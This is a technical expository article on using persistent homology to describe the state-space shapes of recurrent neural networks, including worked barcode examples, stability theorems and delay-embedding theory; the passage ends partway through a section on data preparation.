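# Persistent homology and the behavioural manifold of learned dynamical systems

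## What persistent homology measures, and what a learned dynamical system is

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for describing the shape of a finite set of points. It joins points at larger and larger distances, counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities that result, and records the range of distances over which each one lasts. It needs only the distances between points, so it works on sets with too many dimensions to plot.

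A trained neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next passes through thousands of states while it does its task. Each state is a list of numbers, one per unit, so the states together trace out a shape in a space with as many axes as the network has units. That shape tends to reflect the task. For example, a network that stores an angle may keep its states close to a ring. A researcher can therefore begin with the fairly crude question of how many pieces and holes the set of states has.

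### A network as a dynamical system

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures, define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without any need for the full history. A feedforward network has no state in this sense. It maps an input to an output and carries nothing over. A recurrent network does have one, and a small example is enough to show most of what can happen:

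h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + V u(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the state at step t, a list of N numbers for N units, and u(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the weights between units, V holds the weights from the input, and b is a constant offset. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the state space is an N-dimensional cube. A trajectory is the sequence h(0), h(1), h(2), .... The system is *learned* because training determined the values of W, V and b. Otherwise, the same mathematics describes it as describes a pendulum or a population model.

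A single unit with W = 2, no input and no offset follows the rule h → tanh(2h). Starting at 0.1, the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and settles at about 0.96. Starting at −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. These two values are *fixed points*, states that the rule leaves unchanged. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because the slope of the rule there is 2, so each step doubles a small displacement. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a displacement shrinks sixfold per step. (With more units, the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope.) A stable fixed point is the simplest *attractor*, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay in. This one-unit network can store one bit. With V = 1, a single input of −3 moves the state from 0.96 to −0.80, after which it settles at −0.96 and stays there.

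With two units, the network can rotate its state. Suppose W turns the state by 30° and enlarges it by a factor of 1.1. A state near the origin spirals outwards until the shrinking effect of tanh balances the enlargement, at a radius of roughly 0.6, and then circulates. A closed loop that attracts nearby states in this way is called a *limit cycle*. Strictly, that term applies to continuous-time systems. This network moves in discrete steps, about twelve per lap, so a mathematician would call its loop an *invariant circle*.

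Four units can hold two such pairs. If the two rotations share no common period, with each other or with the time step, the combined state never repeats exactly. Each pair's position is given by one angle, and the two independent angles together specify a point on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Motion that winds round the torus without closing up is *quasiperiodic*. Finally, a *strange attractor* is a bounded set with structure at every scale, on which nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast. The best-known example is the two-winged attractor of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection.

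Several of these objects appear in networks that nobody designed to contain them. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). In one task, the network has to hold three bits, each the sign of the last pulse on its own input line. The trajectories roughly trace the corners of a cube, and a representative network has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable fixed points between them that route the state from corner to corner. In another task, the network receives a constant number and has to produce a sine wave of the matching frequency. Its states follow a separate loop for each frequency, with a single fixed point in the middle of each loop.

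### The behavioural manifold

A network's "behavioural manifold" is the set of states it visits while doing its task, over a stated range of inputs. This is one of the less settled names for that set. Researchers more often call it a neural manifold, an invariant manifold or an attractor, although these three terms are not synonyms.

*Neural manifold* is the loosest of these terms. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) uses "manifold-like" for the patterns that arise when the activity of a population of units varies, either with the stimulus or through the population's recurrent dynamics. A trajectory that starts in an *invariant manifold* never leaves it. An attractor has this property and also draws in nearby trajectories. A network that constantly receives new inputs may never settle on an attractor, but it still visits a definite set of states.

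The term "behavioural manifold" is also used in another sense. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fit an "activation manifold" to a language model's internal states and use "behavior manifold" only for its output probabilities. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days of the week, both manifolds were loops with the days in calendar order, and distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99. For months, the correlation was 0.89. This agreement was found on particular tasks, however, and the two manifolds lie in different spaces. The internal sense is the one that matters for dynamics, where the manifold is the set of states the system visits under specified inputs, treated as a continuous shape.

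"Manifold" is a loose term here. Strictly, a manifold looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space near each of its points. A figure of eight doesn't at its crossing, and a strange attractor usually doesn't anywhere. Homology doesn't require this property, so the distinction matters little here.

### Why the summary should ignore the axes

Suppose two people train the same small network on the same task from different random starting weights. Unit 3 in one network has no particular relation to unit 3 in the other, and this follows directly from the equation. Let Q be a matrix that reorders the units and flips the sign of some of them. Because tanh acts on each unit separately and satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the state Qh obeys

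Qh(t+1) = tanh(QWQᵀ Qh(t) + QV u(t) + Qb)

which is a network of the same form with different weights. Give it a correspondingly rearranged output layer and it behaves identically. A network of 64 units has 64! such reorderings, each with 2⁶⁴ choices of sign, and training has no reason to prefer any of them. A comparison of states axis by axis would report a difference between networks that are the same.

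Rearrangement of this kind preserves all distances between states, so any method that uses only distances is unaffected by it. But trained networks differ by more than that. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their networks using singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which first finds the best linear alignment between two sets of states, so a change of axes alone could not make two networks look different. The networks still clustered by architecture and by activation function. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture resembled each other more than two trained networks of different architectures did. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers compared the graph of fixed points and the transitions between them, which suggests that the same task had produced roughly the same arrangement with different geometry.

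This is the main reason for wanting a topological summary, though the argument rests on one set of tasks and concerns fixed-point graphs, not homology. A task also may not always determine the solution. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined 3,400 networks on four tasks and stress that networks that perform equally well can have strikingly different internal solutions. How much of the arrangement survives retraining therefore has to be measured case by case, using a summary that does not react to every bend.

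### From a point cloud to a growing complex

An analyst never has the continuous shape, only a finite sample of states called the *point cloud*. A point cloud has no loops because its points are separate. To recover the shape, the analyst has to decide which points count as neighbours, usually by building a *Vietoris–Rips complex*. The analyst chooses a distance r and joins every two points that are at most r apart, then fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. Each point, edge, triangle, tetrahedron or higher analogue is called a *simplex*.

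This works for the right r. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) recount two theorems that show this in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. Jean-Claude Hausmann proved that for a closed smooth manifold and a small enough r, the complex on all the manifold's points has the same holes as the manifold. Janko Latschev extended this to samples that lie close enough to the manifold. But the right r depends on the shape, which the analyst is trying to find out.

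Persistent homology avoids choosing a single r by using every r. As r grows, the complex only gains simplices, so the complexes form a nested family, called a *filtration*. Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian introduced the method under its present name, with a fast algorithm. Their 2002 paper, *Topological Persistence and Simplification*, describes a filtration as "the history of a growing complex" and proposes to classify each change in that history as feature or noise by how long it lasts. Parts of the idea are older. Patrizio Frosini had a version for connected pieces in 1990, and Vanessa Robins studied the holes of sampled spaces in a similar way in 1999.

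### Holes as arithmetic

To define a hole in terms a computer can handle, we start with sets of simplices of the same dimension, such as sets of edges. The sum of two such sets contains the simplices that lie in exactly one of them. This is arithmetic with coefficients 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. The *boundary map* ∂ sends an edge to the sum of its two endpoints, a triangle to the sum of its three edges and a tetrahedron to the sum of its four faces. The boundary of a path of edges from point a to point b is a + b, because every intermediate point occurs twice and cancels. If the path returns to its start, then a = b and the endpoints cancel too, so the boundary is zero. A set with zero boundary is a *cycle*.

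Not every cycle goes round a hole. The three edges of a filled triangle form a cycle, but there is a triangle inside. The general principle is that a cycle surrounds nothing if it is itself the boundary of something one dimension up. Boundaries are always cycles, since applying ∂ twice gives zero, so one can divide the cycles by the boundaries:

H_k = (cycles of dimension k) / (boundaries of sets of dimension k+1)

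This quotient is the k-th *homology group*, H_k. Two cycles represent the same element when they differ by a boundary, like two rubber bands around the same post. The k-th *Betti number* β_k is the dimension of H_k, which equals the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent boundaries. β₀ counts connected pieces, because two points differ by a boundary exactly when a path of edges joins them. β₁ counts loops and β₂ counts enclosed cavities.

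As the distance r grows, every cycle in the complex remains a cycle, but it may become a boundary. A hole therefore has a *birth*, the distance at which it first appears, and a *death*, the distance at which it is filled in or merges with an older hole. Death minus birth is its *persistence*. The *barcode* lists these intervals separately for each dimension. The *persistence diagram* plots each interval as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, so short-lived features lie close to the diagonal.

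### Twelve points on a circle

Twelve points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 are 30° apart. Apart from differences in size and small irregularities, they match one lap of the two-unit network above. The straight-line distance between two points k steps apart round the circle is 2 sin(15° × k), so only six distances occur, and the complex changes only at those distances.

| Distance r | Newly joined points | Pieces, loops and cavities (β₀, β₁, β₂) |
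|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 12, 0, 0 |
| 0.518 | neighbours | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.000 | 2 steps apart | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.414 | 3 steps apart | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.732 | 4 steps apart | 1, 0, 3 |
| 1.932 | 5 steps apart | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2.000 | opposite points | 1, 0, 0 |

The entries for small r are easy to check. At r = 0.518 there are 12 points, 12 edges and no triangles. Eleven edges connect the points into one piece, and the twelfth closes a loop. This gives one independent cycle with no triangle boundaries to subtract, so β₁ = 1. At r = 1.000 there are 24 edges, so there are 24 − 11 = 13 independent cycles. There are also 12 filled triangles, one for each run of three consecutive points, which thicken the rim but leave the middle open. Each triangle has a long edge that no other triangle shares, so their boundaries are independent and β₁ = 13 − 12 = 1.

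At scale √3 ≈ 1.732, points four steps apart form four equilateral triangles across the centre of the circle. One triangle is enough to fill the loop. Each of the other three fills it again, and two separate fillings of the same loop enclose a cavity, so three cavities appear. They are gone by 1.932.

The barcode has a single H1 bar, from 0.518 to 1.732, with a persistence of 1.214. H0 has twelve bars that start at 0, of which eleven end at 0.518 and one never ends. H2 has three bars of length 0.2. These are a by-product of the Vietoris–Rips rule, since a circle has no cavity. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) gives the whole pattern. As r grows, the complex of a full circle takes on the holes of a circle, then of a 3-dimensional sphere, then of a 5-dimensional one and so on, until it has none. The paper's formula for evenly spaced points gives the entries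 in the table, including the three cavities, and adds one hole of dimension five between 1.932 and 2.

The points need not be evenly spaced. Adamaszek and Adams note that for any finite sample of a circle, the complex has the loop at distances below the filling point exactly when every gap between consecutive points is smaller than r. So the bar starts at the widest gap in the sample, while its end depends on the size of the circle. Deleting one of the 12 points leaves a gap of 60°, so the bar starts at 1.000 instead of 0.518 and still ends at 1.732. With random samples, the shape of the complex at any one distance depends on chance. *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples* (2026) lists the possible shapes as separate points, a shape with no holes, an odd-dimensional sphere, or a bouquet of even-dimensional spheres. This is a fair argument for looking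 at the whole barcode rather than at a single distance.

Two papers can give different barcodes for the same point cloud because they measure scale differently. Here, scale is the distance between points, following Chazal and colleagues. Other authors use the radius of a ball around each point, which halves every number, so the same bar runs from 0.259 to 0.866. Adamaszek and Adams measure along the arc of a circle with circumference 1, so their loop fills at one third.

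### What small errors can do

Recorded states are noisy, and different runs give different samples. A theorem limits how much these differences can change the barcode. Persistent homology would be of little use without such a limit.

Comparing two barcodes requires a distance between them. A matching pairs bars of one barcode with bars of the other in the same dimension, and it may leave some bars unpaired. The mismatch between two paired bars is the larger of the differences between their starting points and between their end points. An unpaired bar has a mismatch of half its length, which is how far each end must move to shrink the bar to nothing. The *bottleneck distance* is the smallest value that the largest mismatch can take over all matchings. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) gives the formal version, in terms of points in the two diagrams that lie within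 δ of each other.

The *stability theorem* then says that for two point clouds X and Y

bottleneck distance(X, Y) ≤ 2 × d_GH(X, Y)

where d_GH is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, a measure of how far two spaces are from having the same internal distances. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) spells out the right-hand side in a form that suits recorded states. Match the points of X with those of Y, find the largest change in any pairwise distance, and make that change as small as the choice of matching allows. No endpoint in the best pairing of the barcodes moves by more.

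In outline, Chazal and colleagues prove this by comparing the complexes of X and Y. If the matching changes no distance by more than ε, then any group of points in X that lie within r of one another corresponds to a group in Y that lie within r + ε of one another. Every simplex of X's complex at r therefore has a counterpart in Y's complex at r + ε, and the same holds in the other direction. A hole that is open in X over a long range of distances must be open in Y over nearly the same range, because otherwise the filling in Y could be carried back to X and would close the hole there. An algebraic argument then turns this two-way correspondence into a pairing of bars.

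If each of the twelve points moves by at most 0.1 in any direction, the distance between any two changes by at most 0.2. By the theorem, the loop is then born no later than 0.718 and survives until at least 1.532, so its bar is at least 0.81 long. Any other H1 bar in the disturbed cloud matches no bar in the original, and the theorem limits half the length of such a bar to 0.2, so it can't be longer than 0.4. The true loop therefore remains recognisable, because its bar is at least twice as long as any other H1 bar.

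The theorem also covers infinite sets, so it limits how much sampling can change a barcode. Each point of the full circle lies within 0.261 of one of the twelve samples, so the barcodes of the circle and its sample should agree to within 0.522. The circle's bar starts at 0 and the sample's at 0.518, and both end at 1.732. The difference of 0.518 is just under the bound.

The factor of 2 comes from the distance convention. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) gives this result alongside its counterpart for the Čech complex, which is built from overlapping balls. The counterpart has no factor of 2, because moving the balls' centres by 0.1 changes the radius at which a feature appears or disappears by at most 0.1.

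The theorem requires *every* point to have a partner close by. If one stray state sits at the centre of the circle, it lies at distance 1 from all the others, so at r = 1 it joins to all of them and fills the loop. This single point shortens the bar from 1.214 to 0.482. The 0.1 in the example is the total displacement of a state, which in a network with hundreds of noisy units can be much larger than the noise in any one of them.

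Rotating the space or reordering its axes preserves all distances, so the barcode doesn't change. Smooth bending preserves the Betti numbers of the underlying shape but moves the endpoints of the bars. Doubling the size of a ring doubles both endpoints of its bar. Two networks that store the same angle on rings of different size and curvature should each show one long H1 bar, as long as the bending hasn't brought distant parts of a ring close together, but the two bars may differ in length.

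### Which shapes to expect

With a clean and dense sample, the number of long bars in each dimension should equal the behavioural manifold's Betti number in that dimension.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | A dynamical object that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | 0 | One stable fixed point |
| n separate points | n | 0 | 0 | A memory for n alternatives, such as the eight fixed points of the three-bit task |
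| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 | A limit cycle, or a ring of nearly fixed points that stores an angle |
| Figure of eight | 1 | 2 | 0 | Two cyclic routines that share one state, or, at a coarse scale, the two-winged Lorenz attractor |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | Quasiperiodic motion with two frequencies, or a memory for two independent angles |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 | A continuous set of nearly fixed points that stores a direction in three-dimensional space |

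The Betti numbers of a figure of eight and a torus differ only in β₂, which counts cavities. Loops take much less computation to find than cavities, but an analyst who stops at loops can't distinguish two routines that share a state (a figure of eight) from two independent angles (a torus).

The second of the ring's two entries in the last column comes up often in the study of memory. A state that stays wherever it is put along a ring can store an angle, and theorists call such a set a *continuous attractor*. An exact continuous attractor requires finely tuned weights, so trained networks tend to have an approximate one. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes varied recurrent networks trained to store a circular variable. All of them had a slow invariant manifold, a set along which the state drifts slowly instead of staying still. A limit cycle that the state traverses quickly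 has the same Betti numbers, because homology describes the set of states and not the motion along it.

The row for the point also covers any shape that can shrink to a point without tearing, such as a line segment or a solid ball, because all of these have the same Betti numbers. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a shape in a network trained to make context-dependent decisions. The network's attracting manifold is a curve with a stable fixed point at each end and an unstable one between them, with a branch running from the unstable point to each stable one. The curve is connected and has no loop, so its Betti numbers are 1, 0, 0, the same as for a network that always ends up in one state. If the analyst keeps only the states in which the network has settled, the sample omits the middle of the curve and the Betti numbers become 2, 0, 0, with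 one component for each decision.

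## Choosing which states to record

A barcode depends on which states the analyst keeps, as the decision-making network shows. Before computing anything, the analyst therefore chooses whether to record hidden states or outputs, whether to drive the system or let it run autonomously, which inputs to use, how much of the start of each run to discard, and when to stop.

### Hidden states or outputs

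Hidden states hold the information a system uses to produce its outputs, and the two can have different shapes. In the sine-wave task, the output is a single number whose values fill an interval, with Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, while the hidden states go round a loop. Conversely, a network that counts laps could keep its hidden states on a helix, which has no holes, while its output goes round a ring.

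A recording of hidden states should contain everything that the network carries forward. A long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design, carries two lists of numbers from one step to the next. Saving only one of them gives a projection of the state, which can flatten a loop or make a curve cross itself.

### Driven and autonomous runs

A driven run shows which states the network uses during its task. The resulting shape reflects both the input and the recurrent weights. An autonomous run shows which states the network can sustain without input, and there are two ways to set one up.

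One is to switch the input off, or hold it constant, and watch what remains. This suits a network that is supposed to remember something. The other suits forecasters and feeds the network's own prediction back as its next input. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, treat the driven phase and this closed-loop phase as two separate dynamical systems. In the notation used so far, if the prediction is Rh(t) for some readout matrix R, closing the loop gives

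h(t+1) = tanh((W + VR) h(t) + b)

which is a network with no input and a different recurrent matrix. An *echo state network* keeps W and V at their random initial values, and training sets only R. Its driven states are therefore exactly the same before and after training. Only the closed-loop run can show an effect of training.

### The range of inputs

Inputs determine how much of the behavioural manifold the network visits. Suppose a network stores an angle on a ring of radius 1 and the test inputs skip a 120° stretch. This leaves a gap 1.732 wide in the recorded states. The loop then closes and fills in at the same distance, 1.732, so the H1 bar vanishes even though the network has not changed.

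Varying a second quantity can also change the Betti numbers. In the sine-wave task, testing at three frequencies gives three separate loops. If the loops change smoothly with frequency, a continuous range of frequencies gives a tube, which is connected and has a single loop. A second quantity that is itself cyclic could produce a torus. A Betti number therefore describes a network together with a stated set of inputs.

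### How much of the start to drop

The first states of a run depend on its starting state, so an analyst who wants the long-run behaviour should discard them. How many to discard depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If each step multiplies the difference between two runs by a factor ρ < 1, the network's memory lasts roughly 1/|ln ρ| steps. For ρ = 0.95 this is about 20 steps, but reducing the difference to 1% of its initial size takes about 90. O’Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Embedding of Low‑Dimensional Sensory Dynamics in Recurrent Networks*, found that their networks converged in about 10 steps in some conditions and 50 to 100 in others. An analyst can check convergence directly by running the network from two starting states on the same inputs, then discard every step before the two runs agree.

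Some systems produce their output during the transient, before they reach an attractor. *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network of coupled oscillators that classifies images of handwritten digits. The answer is read out at time 1, but the network doesn't reach its attractor until about time 5 to 10. By then, runs that began from an image have the same overall degree of synchrony as runs that began from random phases. An analyst who waited for the network to settle would record only states that play no part in the classification.

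Transients can also carry information that the final states lack. In *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization*, Chen and Inubushi (2026) trained an echo state network on four Lorenz trajectories that each converge to a stable fixed point. The network, trained on trajectories that included the transients, could predict chaotic motion at parameter values outside its training data. Removing the transients would have left four nearly stationary points.

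### How long to record

A recording has to continue until the gaps between sampled states are small compared with the hole to be detected. One finely sampled lap is enough for a limit cycle, but a torus needs a longer run or more starting points. A quasiperiodic trajectory winds round the torus like thread on a spool, and faster sampling adds points along the thread without narrowing the gaps between neighbouring turns.

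A recording can also be too long. In a network that stores an angle only approximately, states drift along the slow manifold and may eventually collect at a few stable fixed points. Long runs then show separate clusters instead of a ring. Many short runs from different starting angles capture the ring better, provided that each run lasts long enough to reach the slow manifold but ends before most of the drift occurs.

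### When only one output is visible

If the internal states are out of reach, successive values of a single output can stand in for them. The analyst picks a delay τ and forms the points

(x(t), x(t+τ), x(t+2τ), ...)

with a fixed number of coordinates. This is a delay embedding. It works because the variables of a coupled system influence one another, so the recent history of one variable contains traces of the rest.

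Floris Takens proved in 1981 that successive values of a single measurement are usually enough to recover the topology of a system's states. Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, give a precise version due to Jeremy Huke. Let the states form a compact manifold M of dimension m, and let φ be the rule that moves the state forward by τ. Both φ and its inverse must be smooth. Only finitely many states may repeat after 2m steps or fewer, and at each state with a period shorter than 2m, the linear approximation to one full period must have distinct eigenvalues. Then, for a generic smooth measurement, the map from M to vectors of 2m+1 or more successive values is an *embedding*, meaning that it is smooth, gives different states different vectors and has a smooth inverse. The image therefore has the same topology as M.

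The number 2m+1 comes from counting dimensions. Two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points, and shifting one slightly only moves the crossings, but in three dimensions a slight shift separates the curves. In general, two m-dimensional sheets in N dimensions tend to meet in a set of dimension 2m − N, so when N is greater than 2m they generally don't meet. Three values are therefore enough for a circle and five for a torus, though a particular system may need fewer.

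"Generic" excludes some unlucky measurements. A torus has two angles, and cos θ₁ depends only on the first, so its delay vectors trace a single loop for any number of delays. The measurement cos θ₁ + 0.01 cos θ₂ depends on both angles and can produce a torus, but that torus is about a hundred times thinner in one direction than in the other, and a little noise hides it. The theorem guarantees the topology of a perfect, infinite sample but does not constrain the length of the bars.

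### A cosine with two coordinates

The simplest periodic signal shows how much depends on τ. Take x(t) = cos t and plot the points (cos t, cos(t+τ)). If we turn the axes by 45°, the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. Standard trigonometric identities turn them into

√2 cos(τ/2) cos(t + τ/2) and √2 sin(τ/2) sin(t + τ/2)

up to sign. The points therefore trace an ellipse with semi-axes √2 cos(τ/2) and √2 sin(τ/2).

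With τ = 0.1, the ellipse has semi-axes of 1.41 and 0.07. Points on opposite sides join at a distance of about 0.14, so the H1 bar of a dense sample ends there. Errors that move each point by 0.035 could erase the bar, since they can shift each of its ends by 0.07. With τ = π/2, a quarter of the period, both semi-axes equal 1, so the ellipse is a circle and its bar ends at 1.73.

Sparse sampling worsens the effect of a short delay. Suppose the recording contains one value every 0.1 time units and covers a single lap. Neighbouring points near the middle of the ellipse are then also about 0.14 apart. The loop closes at almost the same distance at which its two sides start to join, so the bar is very short even though the signal is perfectly periodic and free of noise.

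At τ = π, half the period, the second value is always minus the first, so the ellipse collapses to a line. At τ = 2π the two values are equal, and it collapses again. More coordinates don't help because they only repeat the same values. Takens' theorem excludes these cases because 2m = 2 for a circle, and *every* state repeats after one or two steps at these delays.

### How wide to make the window

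Perea and Harer (2013), in *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, worked out the general case. They slide a window of length Mτ along the signal and record M+1 equally spaced values from each position. For cos(Lt), whose period is 2π/L, the points again trace an ellipse. Its squared semi-axes are

½ [ (M+1) ± |sin(L(M+1)τ) / sin(Lτ)| ]

and setting M = 1 and L = 1 recovers the values above. The loop is roundest when the fraction is zero, which happens for the window length

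Mτ = (M/(M+1)) × period

so the window should be slightly shorter than one period. With three coordinates it covers two thirds of a period, and with 21 coordinates about 95%. The formula needs at least three coordinates. With two it would give half a period, where the loop collapses, and the best delay is a quarter period instead.

At the best window, the ellipse is a circle of radius √((M+1)/2), which is 1.22 for three coordinates and 3.24 for 21. Extra coordinates therefore lengthen the bar even when the signal hasn't changed. Independent noise in each value displaces the points by an amount that also grows as √(M+1), so a longer bar from a longer window is not by itself stronger evidence of a loop.

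Perea and Harer extend the result to other periodic signals by writing the signal as a sum of sines and cosines and keeping finitely many terms. They bound how far the discarded terms can move any point, and the stability theorem therefore bounds the change in the barcode. The length of the longest H1 bar then serves as a periodicity score for repeating patterns of any shape. They were motivated by gene-expression data, where the most successful existing methods looked for patterns resembling a cosine. The period of a network's output is often unknown, so the analyst can try a range of window lengths and see which one produces the longest H1 bar.

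### Why a driven network copies the shape of its driver

A recurrent network that receives a signal can form its own equivalent of the delay vectors an analyst would build, which affects how to interpret its driven states.

Let x(t) be the state of an outside system, the *driver*, which follows its own rule φ. At each step the network receives only a measurement u(t) = ω(x(t)). Start two copies of the network in different states and give them the same inputs. At each step, W acts on the difference between the copies, and tanh cannot enlarge the result because its slope never exceeds 1. If W stretches no vector by more than a factor ρ < 1, the difference shrinks by at least that factor every step. The two copies converge, so after a while the state depends only on past inputs. The driver's present state determines those inputs, because φ can run backwards. It follows that

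h(t) = f(x(t))

for some function f, once the transient is over. This condition is *generalised synchronisation*. The network's states then lie on f(M), an image of the driver's own manifold.

For a linear network with h(t+1) = A h(t) + C u(t), Grigoryeva and colleagues write f explicitly as a sum over past measurements, where the measurement from j steps ago is weighted by AʲC. If A shifts each entry of the state down one place and C writes the newest measurement at the top, the state is a list of recent measurements, which is Takens' delay vector. Delay embedding is therefore a special case of generalised synchronisation.

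Two untrained linear units can produce a ring. Let the input be a cosine that advances by 0.1 radians per step. The first unit copies the newest input, and the second adds the input to half its own previous value. Both units then follow cosines of the same period, with the second about 0.1 radians behind the first. Scaled to equal amplitude, they trace the same thin ellipse as before, with a half-width of 0.07. If the second unit keeps 0.95 of its previous value, the lag rises to about 1.05 radians and the half-width to 0.71. Both networks reproduce the topology of the driver, but only the one with the longer memory would give a clear bar.

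### The embedding theorems

These two units reproduce a circle, but f could map two different driver states to the same network state. Several theorems give conditions under which this is unlikely.

Hart and colleagues studied echo state networks with random weights and more than 2m units, driven by one measurement of an m-dimensional system. They proved that f is an embedding with positive probability if W shrinks differences fast enough, and conjectured that the probability is one. Grigoryeva and colleagues proved that linear networks with random weights and more than 2m units give an embedding with probability one for a generic measurement.

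*Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2025) extended this to non-linear update rules in discrete time. If N is greater than twice the driver's dimension, a generic rule among those that synchronise embeds the driver's attractor. "Generic" here is defined over all smooth update rules, and tanh networks with N units are a small subset of these, so the result may not hold for a typical tanh network. Hart argues that it nevertheless explains the success of random echo state networks, because large ones can approximate any such rule.

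None of this guarantees that distances are preserved. Hart also proves that there is an update rule that preserves lengths and angles along the manifold, but a randomly chosen rule might not. Even a rule that preserves them may fold the manifold, which changes the straight-line distances that a Vietoris–Rips complex normally uses.

O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella specialised the theory to drivers that move quasiperiodically on a circle or a torus. In general, the network has to shrink differences faster than running the driver backwards spreads nearby states apart. This is a serious restriction for a chaotic driver, but a steady rotation doesn't spread states apart, so any ρ < 1 is enough. A hidden dimension N > 2d then suffices for a driver of dimension d, so three units are enough for a circle and five for a torus, as in Takens' theorem.

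The input signal still limits what a network can contain. Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, point out that a network's output can be an embedding only if its input history already is one. For a linear network, rearranging h(t+1) = W h(t) + y(t) + b gives y(t) = h(t+1) − W h(t) − b, so successive states contain the corresponding inputs and, beyond the starting state, no other information. If the measurement misses one of the driver's two angles, or the sampling interval is half a period, a larger network won't recover the missing information.

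### Counting colliding states

These theorems assume fixed weights that shrink differences for every input, and training may break that assumption. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella therefore trained tanh networks to predict the next input and looked for *collisions*, in which clearly different driver states lead to nearly the same hidden state. They used a circle driver with N from 2 to 8 and a torus driver with N from 3 to 12, with three random seeds. Both ranges start below the theoretical thresholds, which are 3 for the circle and 5 for the torus.

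Collisions were rare even below the thresholds and became rarer as N grew. The paper's abstract describes a sharp improvement at 2d+1, but its discussion describes a smooth decline in collisions. A smooth decline fits the dimension count better, since a curve in a plane crosses itself only at isolated points. Three seeds are too few to settle the shape of the decline, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a network just below the threshold loses its ring or torus altogether.

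The second finding is that training usually broke the theorem's assumption by pushing the largest stretching factor of W above 1, to values between 1.02 and 1.48. The factor stayed below 1 only in the networks that started with the strongest shrinking. The trained networks still behaved as if synchronised in every condition that the researchers tested. Persistent homology also showed one dominant H1 bar for the circle driver, though the result for the torus was less clear.

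The one-unit network from the previous section shows how this is possible. With W = 2 and no input, it has two stable states, and the side of zero it starts on determines which one it settles into. With a constant input of 3, the rule becomes h → tanh(2h + 3). The input pushes the unit into the flat part of tanh, where the rule's slope is at most 0.84 for any h between −1 and 1, so differences between starting states shrink at every step. A network can therefore shrink differences under the inputs it actually receives, even if it wouldn't under all inputs.

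Accurate prediction can also keep states apart, without requiring any shrinking. Suppose a readout predicts the next several measurements from the hidden state with an error of at most ε. If two driver states shared a hidden state, they would get the same prediction, so their true next measurements could differ by at most 2ε. Driver states whose next measurements differ by more than that must therefore have different hidden states. This argument requires a bound on the *worst* error, but training controls only the average, so rare driver states may still share a hidden state.

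### What the input explains

The theorems cover random, untrained networks, so if an analyst drives a trained network with a rotating signal and finds a ring, the ring may be the shape of the input and not something the network learned. An echo state network can't have learned the ring, because training doesn't change its driven states. In a network with trained recurrent weights, training may have widened the loop or reduced collisions, but the Betti numbers alone can't show this. The obvious comparison is an untrained network of the same design, driven by the same input.

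This explanation applies only to networks that forget their starting state and receive input from a low-dimensional deterministic system. A network that has to hold an angle after the signal stops is different because its state depends on information that is no longer in the input. An autonomous run, with the input held constant, distinguishes the two cases. If the network shrinks all differences between states, every state converges to a single fixed point and the ring disappears. If the ring remains, the recurrent weights are maintaining it.

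The corresponding test for a forecaster is to close the loop. Chen and Inubushi start from the ideal readout, which inverts f to recover the driver's state exactly from the network's state. With this readout, the autonomous network follows the driver's dynamics on f(M) in different coordinates. A trained readout approximates the ideal one, so a closed-loop run with the wrong shape suggests that training failed in a way the driven states could not reveal.

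A loop in an autonomous run is still not proof of learning. The two-unit network that rotates and slightly enlarges its state has an attracting loop without training, and larger random networks can have one too. Autonomous runs therefore also need a comparison with an untrained network.

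## Preparing the data and computing the barcode

A recording of a network is a table with one row per state and one column per unit. Before computing a barcode from it, an analyst may rescale the columns, reduce their number, choose a distance between rows and discard most of the rows. Any of these steps can create or destroy a hole.

### Scaling the units

Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the units that vary most. Suppose one unit follows cos θ and another follows 0.1 sin θ. The states then form a thin ellipse with a short H1 bar, as they do when the delay is short. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation turns the ellipse into a circle and lengthens the bar.

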